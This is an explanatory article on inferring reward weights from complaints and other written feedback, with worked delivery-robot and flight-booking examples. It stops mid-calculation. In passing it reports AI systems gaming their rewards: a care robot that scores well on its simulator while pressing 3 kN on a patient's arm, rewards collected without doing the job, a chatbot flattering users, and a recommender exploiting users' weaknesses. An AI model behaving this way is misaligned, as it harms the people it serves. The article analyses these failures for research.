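# Learning reward and penalty weights from free-text feedback and incident reports

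## How a written complaint can be evidence about reward weights

A reward function is a formula that scores what an automated system does. Some systems use the formula directly, comparing the available actions and taking the one with the highest score. For other systems, developers use it during training to strengthen behaviour that scores well. The formula is very often a weighted sum. The designer lists some measurable properties of behaviour, such as speed or collision risk, which engineers call features and write as φ. Each feature has a reward weight, w, a number that sets how much it counts. The reward, written w·φ, is the sum of every feature multiplied by its weight. A term that lowers the reward is called a penalty term.

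People who have to live with such a system describe its behavior rather than its weights. They write that it is rude or slow, or that it nearly ran over the dog. These remarks contain incomplete information about what the weights should be, but there is a fairly general way to extract it.

Suppose a robot delivers hot meals along city pavements, and its designer gives its reward three penalties: 1 point per minute of travel, 0.2 points per harsh stop and 20 points per near miss with a pedestrian. Harsh stops spill the soup and startle people walking behind. On a certain street the robot can drive briskly, taking 10 minutes with three harsh stops, or gently, taking 12 minutes with none. Neither trip involves a near miss. The brisk trip scores −10.6 and the gentle one −12, so the robot drives briskly and the soup spills. The gentle trip scores higher if the penalty for a harsh stop is more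 than two thirds of a point. At 0.8 points, for example, the brisk trip scores −12.4.

### Why the designer's numbers are often wrong

No handbook lists the right penalty for a harsh stop. Somebody has to decide how many minutes of delay a spilled soup is worth, and how many spilled soups go into one frightened pedestrian. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked at how well researchers had managed this for cars. They reviewed 19 publications on driving software trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error against a reward. For nine of these they could work out the total score of two simple trips. In one trip the car crashes halfway to its destination; in the other it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher score. Knox and colleagues then calculated how often a car could crash before each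 function would rate staying parked above driving at all. Even the strictest would accept about 2,000 times the crash rate that they estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where this hardly matters.)

These designers were competent, so their method is partly to blame. Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward, and all eight had written a weighted sum and then adjusted it by hand until the learned driving looked right. Weights tuned this way suit the scenes the designer happened to watch. The reward can also omit features entirely. If it counts progress towards the destination but not the passenger's experience, it doesn't penalize jerky driving, even if the designer would want it to.

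Language models now write many of these reward functions, but the same problems remain. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model proposes a reward function, then revises it based on the behaviour that results from training. Most of the generated functions were still weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the coefficients. In one simulated care task, a robot trained this way to scratch a patient's itch did well on the simulator's built-in score, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Neither the generated reward nor the simulator's score was enough to prevent this. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) identifies three recurring failures in weighted sums: terms that count the same thing twice, rewards that a system can collect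 without doing the job, and weights that don't match people's preferences.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a system should treat the reward function it receives as evidence about what the designer wants, written with particular training scenes in mind, and should be cautious in other kinds of scenes. If the designer's weights are treated this way, a customer's email can also be used as evidence about what the weights should be.

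Written feedback has one large advantage over other kinds of evidence, which is that people can use it to explain their reasons. If a customer drops the robot service for a rival, her choice alone doesn't show whether she left because the rival was gentler, cheaper, quieter or painted a nicer colour. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) illustrates the problem with a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume the student wanted small classes, not a name earlier in the alphabet, but the standard statistical model of choice treats both differences as equally plausible reasons. The paper reports two experiments with about 450 participants each, on moral dilemmas and on films. Participants saw plain-language statements of what a model would infer from each choice, and could keep, delete or re-grade them. Their corrections improved the model's predictions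 of choices it had not yet seen. However, a free-form complaint is harder to use than corrections to ready-made statements.

### From a sentence to a probability

The general scheme is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(w | text) ∝ P(text | w) · P(w)

The prior, P(w), is the probability that the right weights are w before anyone reads the text. The noise model, P(text | w), is the probability that a person whose preferences are w would write this text. It has to allow for people who exaggerate, blame the wrong thing or never write. Multiplying the two and scaling the result so that the probabilities add up to one (the ∝ sign stands for this scaling) gives the posterior, which is the distribution over possible weights given the text.

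Everything difficult sits in the noise model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, gave it a general form. On their account every kind of feedback is a choice from a set of things the person could have said or done, and the person chooses more or less in line with the reward she has in mind. A comparison of two video clips obviously fits. Less obviously, so does switching a robot off, because the person could have left it running. Two ingredients turn the idea into a calculation. The first is the set of options, C. The second is a grounding function, ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour, since a sentence has no reward of its own and only behaviour does. In the simplest case the probability that the person picks option c* is

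P(c* | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c))),

where r is the reward she has in mind and the sum runs over all options c in C. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 every option is equally likely whatever she wants, so her choice carries no information. As β grows without limit she always takes the best option, and each choice becomes a hard constraint on the weights. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming a person who on average gets within some margin of the best reward and is otherwise as unpredictable as possible; a wider margin means a smaller β. Researchers still use it: *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) writes it with the same β and with the reward as a weighted sum.

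After a brisk delivery, the soup customer can either write that the robot brakes too hard or say nothing. The complaint stands for the gentle trip, and silence stands for the brisk one. If a harsh stop takes 0.8 points off a trip for her, the gentle trip is better by 0.4 points; if it takes off only 0.2, the gentle trip is worse by 1.4. With β = 1, the formula gives a probability of about 0.6 that she complains in the first case and about 0.2 in the second, so even a customer who hardly minds harsh braking sometimes complains about it.

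Suppose the company starts with even odds on whether comfort matters much to her (a weight of 0.8) or little (0.2), and then she complains. The probability of a complaint is 0.6 if comfort matters much to her and 0.2 if it matters little. Multiplying each by the prior of 0.5 gives 0.30 and 0.10, so the probability that comfort matters much rises to 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The calculation is quicker in odds. A complaint is three times as likely if comfort matters much, so it multiplies the odds by three, from 1:1 to 3:1. If she complains about another trip a week later, the odds rise to 9:1 and the probability to 0.9.

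A planner that maximises expected reward uses the average penalty, and it chooses the gentle trip once that average reaches two thirds. After one complaint the average is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, just below the threshold. After two complaints it is 0.74, so the robot slows down.

The choice of β matters as much as the complaint itself, as the same calculation with other values brings out.

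| β | Chance of a complaint if comfort matters much | Chance of a complaint if it matters little | Probability that comfort matters much, after one complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

If an engineer sets β to 3, a single email is enough to change how the robot drives, yet the email contains no evidence that β should be 3 rather than 1.

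### When two complaints are one

The step from 0.75 to 0.9 assumes that the two complaints are conditionally independent given the reward, meaning that once her real preferences are fixed, a complaint on Monday makes a complaint on Friday neither more nor less likely. Jeon and colleagues combine pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, which is correct if this assumption holds. Complaints about two separate trips come close to meeting it. But if the second email only repeats the first because she heard nothing back, it is equally likely whether she minds harsh braking much or little. It therefore multiplies the odds by one, so the probability stays at 0.75 and the robot keeps spilling soup.

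Real cases tend to fall in between. Suppose there is an even chance that the second email just repeats the first, and otherwise it is a fresh complaint with the usual probabilities. The second email then has probability 0.8 if she minds much and 0.6 if she minds little, so the odds that she minds much rise from 3:1 to 4:1, which is a probability of 0.8. The error also grows with each repeat. Ten independent complaints multiply the odds by 59,049, while ten copies of one complaint multiply them by three, and the two can look much the same in an inbox. The assumption also fails when the system itself influences what people write about it, as a chatbot can by flattering them.

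Silence is also evidence, if the formula is right. A customer who minds stays silent with probability 0.4 and one who does not mind with probability 0.8, so a week without a complaint lowers the probability that she minds from one half to one third. This holds only if she knew where to complain and would have bothered to, which depends on the reporting rate (the share of harmful events that anyone reports).

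The set of options needs care for a similar reason. A robot that never leaves the depot satisfies the literal meaning of "stop braking so hard". Jeon and colleagues discuss a similar instruction, to keep out of the water, which a robot could obey by standing still. They argue that a person who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so, and the formula accounts for this by comparing what the person said with what they could have said. But the engineer has to guess what else the person could have said, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess can make the inference worse. They also point out that the choice of channel carries information. For example, a customer who sent an email could have pressed the stop button instead.

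Nobody can write down a full noise model for open-ended text. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the Bayesian scheme to spoken remarks in simulated driving, and says that it is not feasible to model how people come to utter particular sentences. Instead, a language model reads the remark in context and proposes how far each weight should move, with a confidence for each. The system then treats that proposal as a noisy measurement of the change the person wants, and relies on it more where the confidence is high. This makes the calculation possible, but it depends on the language model's readings being right on average and its confidence being well calibrated. Abi Nader and colleagues list both as assumptions and call the calibration of language models an open problem. Jeon and colleagues warn that a system with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than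 a designer would have written by hand.

### What the words leave open

Even a perfect noise model would leave some things undetermined, including the overall scale of the weights. In the formula, β appears only multiplied by the reward, so doubling every weight and halving β gives the same probabilities. A furious email may come from someone who cares twice as much as other people, or from someone who cares the same amount but is more consistent about saying so. (The soup example avoids the problem by fixing a minute at one point and β at 1.) This is harmless for a planner, since doubling all the weights doesn't change the ranking of trips. Abi Nader and colleagues therefore rescale both the learned and the true weights to a common length before measuring the error. The scale does matter when someone adds the learned reward to another one, such as a fixed penalty for near misses, because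 it then determines which outweighs the other.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies this kind of ambiguity in general. Several reward functions can fit the same data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. The ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended application. On the soup street, any penalty above two thirds produces the gentle trip, so it doesn't matter whether the right figure is 0.8 or 5. On a street where avoiding the same three harsh stops takes ten extra minutes, the threshold is about 3.3, so a penalty of 5 produces the gentle trip but 0.8 does not. A complaint about the soup street is weak evidence about which of those penalties is right.

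If no complaint mentions a feature on the designer's list, its weight stays at the prior. A complaint about braking, for example, has no bearing on the penalty for near misses. A feature missing from the list is a worse problem. Suppose the robot's motor whines and a customer writes that the thing is unbearable. There is no weight for noise, so the complaint is lost, or the software that reads it counts it as a complaint about harsh stops. Abi Nader and colleagues also use a fixed list of features, and the ordinary drivers in their study often said things like "move to the right lane", which matches no feature on the list.

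Wojtowicz and colleagues instead had a language model draw up the list of dimensions from reasons someone might give for choosing each option. Their ten or fifteen named dimensions covered about 14 to 17 per cent of the variation among moral dilemmas, films and wines, and 6 per cent of the variation among chatbot answers. Much of the remaining variation may not matter to anyone, but some of it may.

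The hardest question is whether a complaint expresses a preference or a bias. The parameter β allows for random error, which averages out over many complaints. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that much human error is systematic. People weigh losses more heavily than gains, answer differently when the framing changes, and misjudge small probabilities. Suppose a thousand customers read the same news story about a robot that hit a child, and all of them demand that their own robots stop at every driveway. They may value safety that highly, or they may be overestimating a tiny risk. More complaints will not settle which is true, because they would all carry the same error.

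Gorman and Armstrong (2022) argue in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that no amount of behaviour is enough to recover people's preferences without added assumptions about what counts as a failure to act on them. Behaviour results from people's preferences together with their ways of failing to act on them, and that pair holds strictly more information than the behaviour does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a similar earlier result by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, which shows that even a rule favouring simpler explanations cannot exclude the absurd hypothesis that people consistently work against their own wishes.

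A customer's words help because they state what she wants, but Gorman and Armstrong note that people often do not say what they really want. They use a toy simulation of a video recommendation service to illustrate the harm of getting this wrong. A system given both the tastes and the weaknesses of its users, and designed only to get videos watched to the end, succeeded about 77 per cent of the time but left users worse off than if they had done something else. A system that always picked the video the user would prefer got videos watched to the end only about 46 per cent of the time but left users better off. Working systems deal with the problem by making assumptions. Abi Nader and colleagues, for instance, assume that the language model's reading is an unbiased estimate of the change in preferences.

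A more radical objection is that w may not exist. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people do not always have a rate at which they would trade one value for another, and that learning a reward suits only narrow tasks in which they are willing to make such trades. Weighing soup against minutes is surely such a task, but the objection has more force for a general-purpose assistant.

### Where the correction can go

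Once the company believes that harsh stops deserve a higher penalty, what it can change depends on how the machine chooses its actions. The delivery robot has a planner that compares possible trips by w·φ and takes the best one. Its weights are a short list of numbers that an engineer can read, and a change to them takes effect on the next trip. The simulated car of Abi Nader and colleagues works this way.

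A chatbot has no such list. The reward was used in training its policy, the model that chooses what it says. A correction can enter that training process at three points. One is the rubric, the written criteria in the prompt of a grader, which is a language model that scores outputs. A developer can turn a complaint that the chatbot never admits mistakes into a new line in the rubric without choosing a numerical weight. How heavily the line counts depends on how the grader applies it, which the developer can only find out by testing.

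Another is the reward model, which developers train to give scores that they then use as the reward. The complaint becomes training data, and afterwards there may be no single identifiable weight. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the ideal as a set of quality dimensions, such as accuracy, coherence, politeness and length, whose weights depend on the question and the two answers being compared. If that is right, a complaint about curt replies to a medical question is poor evidence about how much to penalize curt replies to a request for a bus timetable. The paper adds that when a reward model writes a critique before it judges, the weighing sometimes happens in the critique rather than in arithmetic.

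The third place a complaint can affect training is the weighting of reward signals. Training often combines several signals, each with its own coefficient, and a developer can raise or lower any of them. This is quick but crude, because lowering a coefficient also weakens any good behaviour that signal was supporting. Whichever of the three places the developer changes, the chatbot's behaviour stays the same until the developer retrains it.

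The company can also leave the reward unchanged and add a separate rule that the robot never brakes harder than a set limit, however many minutes harder braking would save. Jeon and colleagues see a need for something similar in safety-critical systems such as autonomous cars, where designers may have to limit in advance how far user feedback can change the reward. But a fixed rule is all-or-nothing and makes no use of the difference between 0.75 and 0.9. If the company caps the braking force because of one spilled soup, the cap also applies when a child runs out in front of the robot.

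## A teaching game in which remarks are turned into weights

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) tried to learn a person's reward weights from whatever that person chose to type. Most earlier systems accepted only one prescribed kind of input, such as commands. To collect unrestricted feedback, they built a small game in which one person had to teach another by chat. They recorded the messages and later replaced the pupil with software.

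### What the teachers typed

The players were 208 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, working in 104 pairs. One member of each pair, the learner, steered a robot around the screen and collected coloured shapes. Every shape was worth between −10 and 10 points, but the learner saw only its colour and outline. The other member, the teacher, saw the points as well. A shape's colour determined whether it added or subtracted points, and its outline determined how many. In one of the 36 versions, for example, pink squares were worth 8 to 10 points and pink triangles 1 to 3.

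Each level had 20 shapes, five in each corner, and the learner had eight seconds, enough time to reach one corner. The teacher then had unlimited time to send messages before the next level. A game lasted ten levels. Players earned $1.50 plus a bonus of up to a dollar that depended on the learner's score, so the teacher had a reason to help.

The messages fell into three kinds. In 63 per cent of the rounds the teacher evaluated what the learner had just done ("Not a good move"). In 34 per cent she described what was valuable or worthless ("I think Yellow is bad"). In only 6 per cent did she give an instruction, and it was about something the learner should have done already ("Top left would have been better"). These shares are approximate because they come from a trained classifier.

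Teachers began with descriptions and moved toward evaluations as the learners improved. On the sixth level, where learners did badly, teachers moved back toward descriptions. A system that could interpret only praise and blame would therefore miss much of what people say when it is performing worst.

Some teachers misunderstood the task or sent irrelevant messages, and some learners ignored their teachers, who got annoyed. Sumers and colleagues kept all of this in the data.

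### From a remark to a number

The software splits each message at its punctuation and treats each piece as a separate remark. It then has to determine which features each remark is about and how favourable the remark is.

For the first job, the classifier sorts the remark into one of the three kinds. The researchers trained it on 685 remarks from pilot games. An evaluation is about whatever the learner just collected. An instruction is about the shapes in the corner it names. A description is about the shapes whose colour or outline it mentions, which the software finds by matching words against a list of synonyms. The result is f, a list of nine numbers, one for each combination of colour and outline, scaled to add up to one. If the learner has just collected three pink squares and a yellow circle, and the teacher types "good job", f is 0.75 for pink squares, 0.25 for yellow circles and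 zero for everything else.

The software uses VADER, an off-the-shelf sentiment analyser designed for social media, for the second job. VADER scores each remark between −1 and 1, and the software multiplies the score by 30. The result is +17 for "Keep it up excellent" and −16 for "I think Yellow is bad".

The central assumption is that this score is a noisy measurement of the reward of the thing remarked on:

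sentiment = f·w + noise,

where the noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and a fixed variance. This is a very simple noise model, and it turns the problem into linear regression, the standard method for finding the weights that best explain a set of scores. Before the first remark, each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 25. That is a standard deviation of 5, so about 95 per cent of the probability lies between −10 and 10.

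Suppose a remark is about pink squares alone and scores +10, and suppose the noise variance is also 25, so that the remark is exactly as trustworthy as the prior. With normal distributions, Bayes' rule comes down to adding precisions, where a precision is one divided by a variance:

posterior precision = 1/25 + 1/25 = 2/25, so the posterior variance is 12.5;

posterior mean = 12.5 × (0/25 + 10/25) = 5.

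The estimate for pink squares moves halfway from the prior to the remark, and its variance halves.

When the teacher praises a trip that collected more than one kind of object, each kind gets some of the credit. If the +10 is for the trip with three pink squares and a yellow circle, the estimate for squares rises to 4.6 and the estimate for circles to 1.5. The two estimates are now linked, because the less the circle contributed to the praise, the more the squares must have. Suppose the teacher next writes that yellow circles are bad, and this scores −10. The estimate for circles falls to −4.1, and the estimate for squares rises to 5.3 even though the second remark was only about circles.

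A drawback of this arithmetic is that the posterior variance depends on the number and subject of the remarks, but not on whether they agree. If one remark puts pink squares at +10 and the next puts them at −10, the estimate returns to 0 with a variance of 8.3. The learner is now more confident than at the start that pink squares are worth about nothing, even though it is more likely that somebody made a mistake.

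To keep the arithmetic simple, I use a noise variance of 25, which is far from the real system's value.

Sumers and colleagues chose 0.5 by trying out values. With that setting, a single remark of +10 moves the estimated value of pink squares to 9.8 and cuts the variance to 0.49, so one remark almost entirely determines the estimate.

Before each level, the learner draws one set of weights at random from the posterior and collects the shapes that score best under it. While the posterior is wide, the draws differ a lot, so the learner tries different things. The learner plays the next level with the new weights, without anyone approving the update.

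### Three learners against people

The software described so far is the "literal" learner, which uses only what the teacher expressed. A second, "pragmatic" learner adds two rules based on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which speakers say no more than they need to and keep to what is relevant. Teachers often typed just "pink circles" or "top left", which a sentiment analyser scores as neutral. The pragmatic learner treats such remarks as praise and scores them +15. It also follows every update with a second one that scores every feature the remark left out at −30, so the weights of features that nobody mentions gradually sink.

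The third learner is a small neural network with no sentiment analyser or word list. It predicts all nine weights directly from the words of the remark and the counts of what the learner collected. The researchers trained it on 388 rounds from 98 teachers, and translated each round into all 36 codes to get more data. They had first discarded many of the successful rounds so that the network would not be biased towards favourable predictions. Its predictions enter the same kind of Bayesian update as the sentiment scores.

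For the live test, Sumers and colleagues recruited 148 new teachers from Prolific, another recruitment site, and paired each with one of the three learners. They also replayed the recorded games between people, giving the software the original remarks. In another test, they drew remarks at random from the whole collection and measured each learner on 100 new levels. All scores are percentages of the highest possible score.

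| Learner | Live teacher | Replayed games | Random descriptions from many teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 | 30.6 | 40.6 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 | 38.2 | 58.2 |
| Neural network | 35.0 | 25.3 | 53.2 |
| Human | 44.3 | – | – |

The pragmatic learner came within two points of the human learners. Across live and replayed games combined, it beat the literal learner by an estimated 7.8 points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). The difference between the network and the literal learner could easily be due to chance.

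The comparison with people is less precise than the decimals imply. Human learners saw their score after every level, which gave them information about the rewards that the software did not have, but some of them were not paying attention. The teachers in the two conditions also came from different websites, and 44 per cent of the possible score is a modest standard.

The network did better than the literal learner when the remarks came from many teachers, but not when it had to learn from one person at a time. The researchers suggest that individual habits of speech may interfere with its learning. It also mishandled descriptions with negative sentiment, which were rare in the game. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to train a similar network on complaints, since most complaints name something and say it is bad.

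### What the regression takes for granted

The regression works only if sentiment is proportional to reward, but a sentiment analyser measures wording. A calm report that a delivery robot rolled over a child's foot could well score close to zero, while a furious complaint about cold soup scores far below zero. The pragmatic learner would handle the calm report even worse, because it would count the report as praise.

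Teachers may also praise progress rather than results. Sumers and colleagues mention an alternative theory in which the teacher responds to the preferences the learner seems to have, rather than to what it did. On that theory, "good job" means roughly "you've got the idea", even if the haul was poor. They did not build a learner based on this theory.

The nine features were very convenient, because they had everyday names and the true reward depended only on them. The researchers had assigned the teachers' preferences themselves, so no teacher could care about something missing from the list.

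The teachers were also paid to cooperate, whereas a customer who wants a refund has a reason to exaggerate. The model cannot account for this. It uses the same noise variance for everyone, so a message from a confused teacher moves the weights as far as one from a careful teacher.

The pragmatic learner's riskiest assumption is that whatever the teacher leaves out is less valuable. This makes sense in a game where the teacher wants to pass on the most useful fact she has. But if a customer writes that she loves how fast the delivery robot is, the same rule would lower the value that the robot puts on gentle braking and on keeping clear of pedestrians. It is unclear how much this rule helped, because the reported scores are for both pragmatic rules together.

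### Comparative remarks as directions

A robot arm's movements are harder to match against a word list than pink squares are. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* by learning the features from data. They also limited the remarks to comparisons, such as "move farther from the stove".

Their data consist of pairs of trajectories, each the full record of one movement of the arm. Each pair comes with a sentence that describes how the second trajectory differs from the first, without expressing a preference. "Move faster" is a correct label if the second trajectory is faster, even if everyone would like the robot to slow down. One neural network converts each trajectory into a list of numbers, φ, and a language model converts each sentence into a list of the same length, d. Training adjusts both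 models until the change in φ from the first trajectory to the second points in the same direction as d. "Farther from the stove" then corresponds to a direction in the learned space, and adding its d to a trajectory's φ gives the position of an imagined trajectory that resembles the original but stays farther from the stove.

When a user watches a trajectory and makes a remark, Yang and colleagues treat it as a choice of the imagined trajectory over the one she saw:

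P(imagined one preferred) = exp r(φ + d) / (exp r(φ + d) + exp r(φ)).

This is the choice formula from the soup example with two options and β = 1, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. The reward r is a neural network, and training maximizes the probability of the remarks users gave. If r were a weighted sum, w·φ, the formula would reduce to 1 / (1 + exp(−w·d)), and a remark would be evidence only about the weights along its own direction. Training also uses the remarks the user could have made but didn't, by scoring the imagined trajectory above those that other remarks would have produced.

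The system largely loses how much change a user asks for, because training pushes every d towards a length of one. "Slightly farther" and "much farther" become steps of about the same size, so the system has to infer the right distance from several remarks. If a user says "farther" about one trajectory and "closer" about another, the distance she wants probably lies between the two.

The first tests used simulated users with hidden weights, in two tasks: lifting a cube and pressing a button. The learned space got the direction right 85 per cent of the time in the first task and 83 per cent in the second, on trajectories and sentences kept out of training. The system learned the hidden reward from fewer queries than a method in which the simulated user chose between two trajectories. However, the simulated users took their sentences from the same collection as the training sentences, so this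 result is weak evidence of how well the system handles unfamiliar wording.

Ten people then taught a real robot arm to take a spoon off a hook without passing over a pan. Each gave 20 rounds of feedback in remarks and 20 by choosing between trajectories, with half starting with each method. The remark method got subjective scores 23.9 per cent higher on average, and each round took 11.3 per cent less time, including typing.

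Some of that saving probably comes from having to watch one trajectory instead of two. The 23.9 per cent measures how people experienced the system, not how accurately it learned their preferences. Participants' ratings of the trajectory that came out best under the learned reward measure that accuracy more directly. Over the whole session these ratings also favoured remarks, though they dipped between the fifth and the tenth. Eight of the ten participants found the convenience of choosing between trajectories satisfactory, against six for remarks. The instructions told participants to avoid the pan for safety reasons, so part of what they taught was not their own preference.

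Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, extended the method so that it chooses which trajectory to show next. It looks for one where the system is unsure what the user will say but the user herself would not be. In information theory this is

information gain = H(remark) − average H(remark given the reward),

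where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. To calculate it, the system needs an explicit model of what people say. Hirota and colleagues assume that a remark is more probable the better it points from the trajectory on show to the one the user would like best. Choosing trajectories this way raised subjective scores by 8.31 per cent on average compared with random choice. They also note that the participants in the original comparison had already used remarks in an earlier experiment, which may have biased them.

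### Leaving the amounts to other evidence

Language models now do much of what word lists and sentiment analysers did in the game, and researchers increasingly combine remarks with other evidence. For example, Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024) used a language model to represent a distribution over possible preferences, based on both remarks and rankings of trajectories.

The simulated car of Abi Nader and colleagues stays closest to the original regression. Here the measurement is of a change in a weight, and it comes with a physical correction, such as a tug on the steering wheel. For each feature,

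new weight = old weight + (s·Δφ + m) / (s/v + 1),

where m is the change that the language model proposes, s is the variance attached to that proposal, v is the prior variance and Δφ is how far the tug moved the feature. With m = 10, s = 25, v = 25 and no tug, the weight rises by 5, exactly as in the calculation for pink squares. A tug with Δφ = 0.2 adds another 2.5. If the remark is vague, so that s is 225 instead of 25, the remark contributes only 1 and the tug 4.5.

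In a simulated robot-arm task, the physical part of the update made no visible difference. The error was 0.044 with it and 0.043 without it, compared with 0.102 for physical corrections alone. But the simulated remarks closely matched the features, and the language model still had information about the correction in the version without the physical part. When 15 non-expert users taught the car, the combined method had a significantly lower error than either of the others. Real users' input was messier than the simulated input. One user said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle, and another said "coin" for "cone".

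*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses language only to identify which features of a scene are relevant. The robot learns its reward from demonstrations, in which a person shows it how to do the task. A demonstration that curves around a laptop has many possible explanations, including a preference for curved paths. The instruction "stay away from the laptop" narrows them down. A language model reads the instruction and marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. Training then penalises the reward model if its score changes when an irrelevant number does. This method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than one that gave the reward model the instruction as an extra input.

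If the instruction is only "stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the person was avoiding. Its answers included the right one 76.4 per cent of the time. Hwang and colleagues also tried deleting the unmarked numbers. This worked when the marks were correct but did badly with the language model's own marks, probably because the reward model could no longer learn from a number deleted by mistake. The pragmatic learner's rule about silence has a similar risk, and a penalty during training is a less drastic way to use the same clue.

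*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) addresses the reliance on a hand-made list of features. Its system, FLEX, uses a language model to add, broaden or remove features in response to a remark. Given "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model adds the distance to the laptop as a feature, broadens it to cover other electronics and removes a feature about a bowl. FLEX then learns the weights from demonstrations. On seven small navigation problems, it scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible behaviour) to 1 (the best). A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. Twelve people also typed corrections for robot-arm tasks, and FLEX learned the intended reward from these together with experts' demonstrations. The researchers had assigned the preferences here too. They warn that the language model's common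 sense fails when a preference is personal or counterintuitive.

FLEX doesn't use what a remark says about how much a feature should count. If the distance to the laptop is already on the feature list, "stay even further away from the laptop" has no direct effect on its weight. FLEX has to learn that weight from demonstrations, which a customer complaining about spilled soup usually doesn't provide.

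## Flight bookings: what a request reveals beyond the choice at hand

When someone tells a booking assistant "I'd like the JetBlue flight", her choice of flight is evidence about her tastes, just as a demonstration such as a click would be. Her wording adds to that evidence, because the JetBlue flight may be the most expensive on the list, yet she didn't call it "the expensive flight". *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that uses both kinds of evidence to estimate a traveller's reward weights, so that it can later choose flights for her from lists she hasn't seen. Most earlier systems that learned rewards from instructions used the wording only to work out which action the speaker wanted, then inferred the reward from that action.

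### The booking game

Lin and colleagues collected the requests through a game between pairs of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with one playing the customer and the other the assistant. The customer received eight random weights, each −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, for features such as airline, price and number of stops. Both players saw three flights, and the customer wrote a message describing the one that scored highest under her weights. In each later round, three new flights appeared, and the assistant could guess the customer's favourite or ask for another message.

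A correct guess earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100 and a request for help lost 20. Counting only these points, guessing is better than asking only when the assistant is more than 64 per cent sure. Both players shared the score, so the customer had a reason to write something that would also help in the next round.

The resulting dataset, FLIGHTPREF, contains 2,568 messages from 813 games. Some messages only identify a flight ("i like the flight that is $64"). Others are close to a full list of likes and dislikes, though even these rarely show how much one feature matters relative to another. Many, like "one stop that is short", do some of both. Lin and colleagues set aside the 91 highest-scoring games for testing, so their results describe people who were unusually good at making themselves understood.

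### A model of the speaker

The noise model here is a model of how a customer with weights w chooses her message u when the flights on offer are M. Lin and colleagues assume that she has two aims. She wants the assistant to book the right flight now, and she wants it to know her tastes for next time:

P(u | w, M) = α · P_action(u | w, M) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | w).

The parameter α is called the customer's nearsightedness. At α = 1 she cares only about today's booking, and at α = 0 she describes her tastes regardless of which flights are listed.

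The first part adds up over the flights ξ on the list:

P_action(u | w, M) = Σ P_refer(u | ξ, M) · P_opt(ξ | w, M).

P_opt is the probability that she wants flight ξ. It is the choice formula from the soup example, proportional to exp(β · w·φ(ξ)). Lin and colleagues set β to infinity, because the customers mostly did ask for their best flight. P_refer is the probability that she would use message u to point to that flight, and it depends on how a listener would understand her:

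P_refer(u | ξ, M) ∝ P_listener(ξ | u, M).

If two flights on the list are with JetBlue, "the JetBlue flight" does not distinguish between them, so the phrase becomes less probable.

Bayes' rule then turns the probability of the message into a posterior over the weights, which serves as the prior for the next message.

Two neural networks supply the parts of the method that nobody could write by hand. One reads a message and estimates which of the three flights the customer means. The other estimates P_reward, the probability that somebody with given weights would write a given message. Lin and colleagues calculate this probability over a fixed list of short messages from the training games. Two simpler versions, which predicted the weights directly from the message without estimating how likely the message was, did 5 to 6 percentage points worse.

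### The JetBlue request in numbers

Suppose the list has a JetBlue flight at $600, a Delta flight at $400 and an American flight at $200. The price feature runs from 0 at $200 to 1 at $600. The customer either likes JetBlue (a weight of 1) or has no airline preference (0), and she prefers either cheap flights (a price weight of −0.5) or expensive ones (+0.5). All four combinations start out equally likely. The random weights in the game produced many customers who prefer expensive flights, and a real traveller whose employer pays may prefer them too.

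Three of the four customers want the JetBlue flight. For the one who likes JetBlue and prefers cheap flights, it scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, against 0 for American and −0.25 for Delta. For the one who has no airline preference and likes expensive flights, it also scores 0.5, her highest score. If the system observes only that a customer chose JetBlue, the probability that she likes JetBlue and the probability that she prefers expensive flights each rise from one half to two thirds, so the system cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

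Now add the words. To keep the sums short, suppose she can say only "the JetBlue flight", "the expensive flight" or "the cheap flight". The first two identify the JetBlue flight equally well, so P_refer is 0.5 for each. Suppose also that a customer who is describing her tastes names the strongest one. With α = 0.5, the value Lin and colleagues used, the message "the JetBlue flight" gives:

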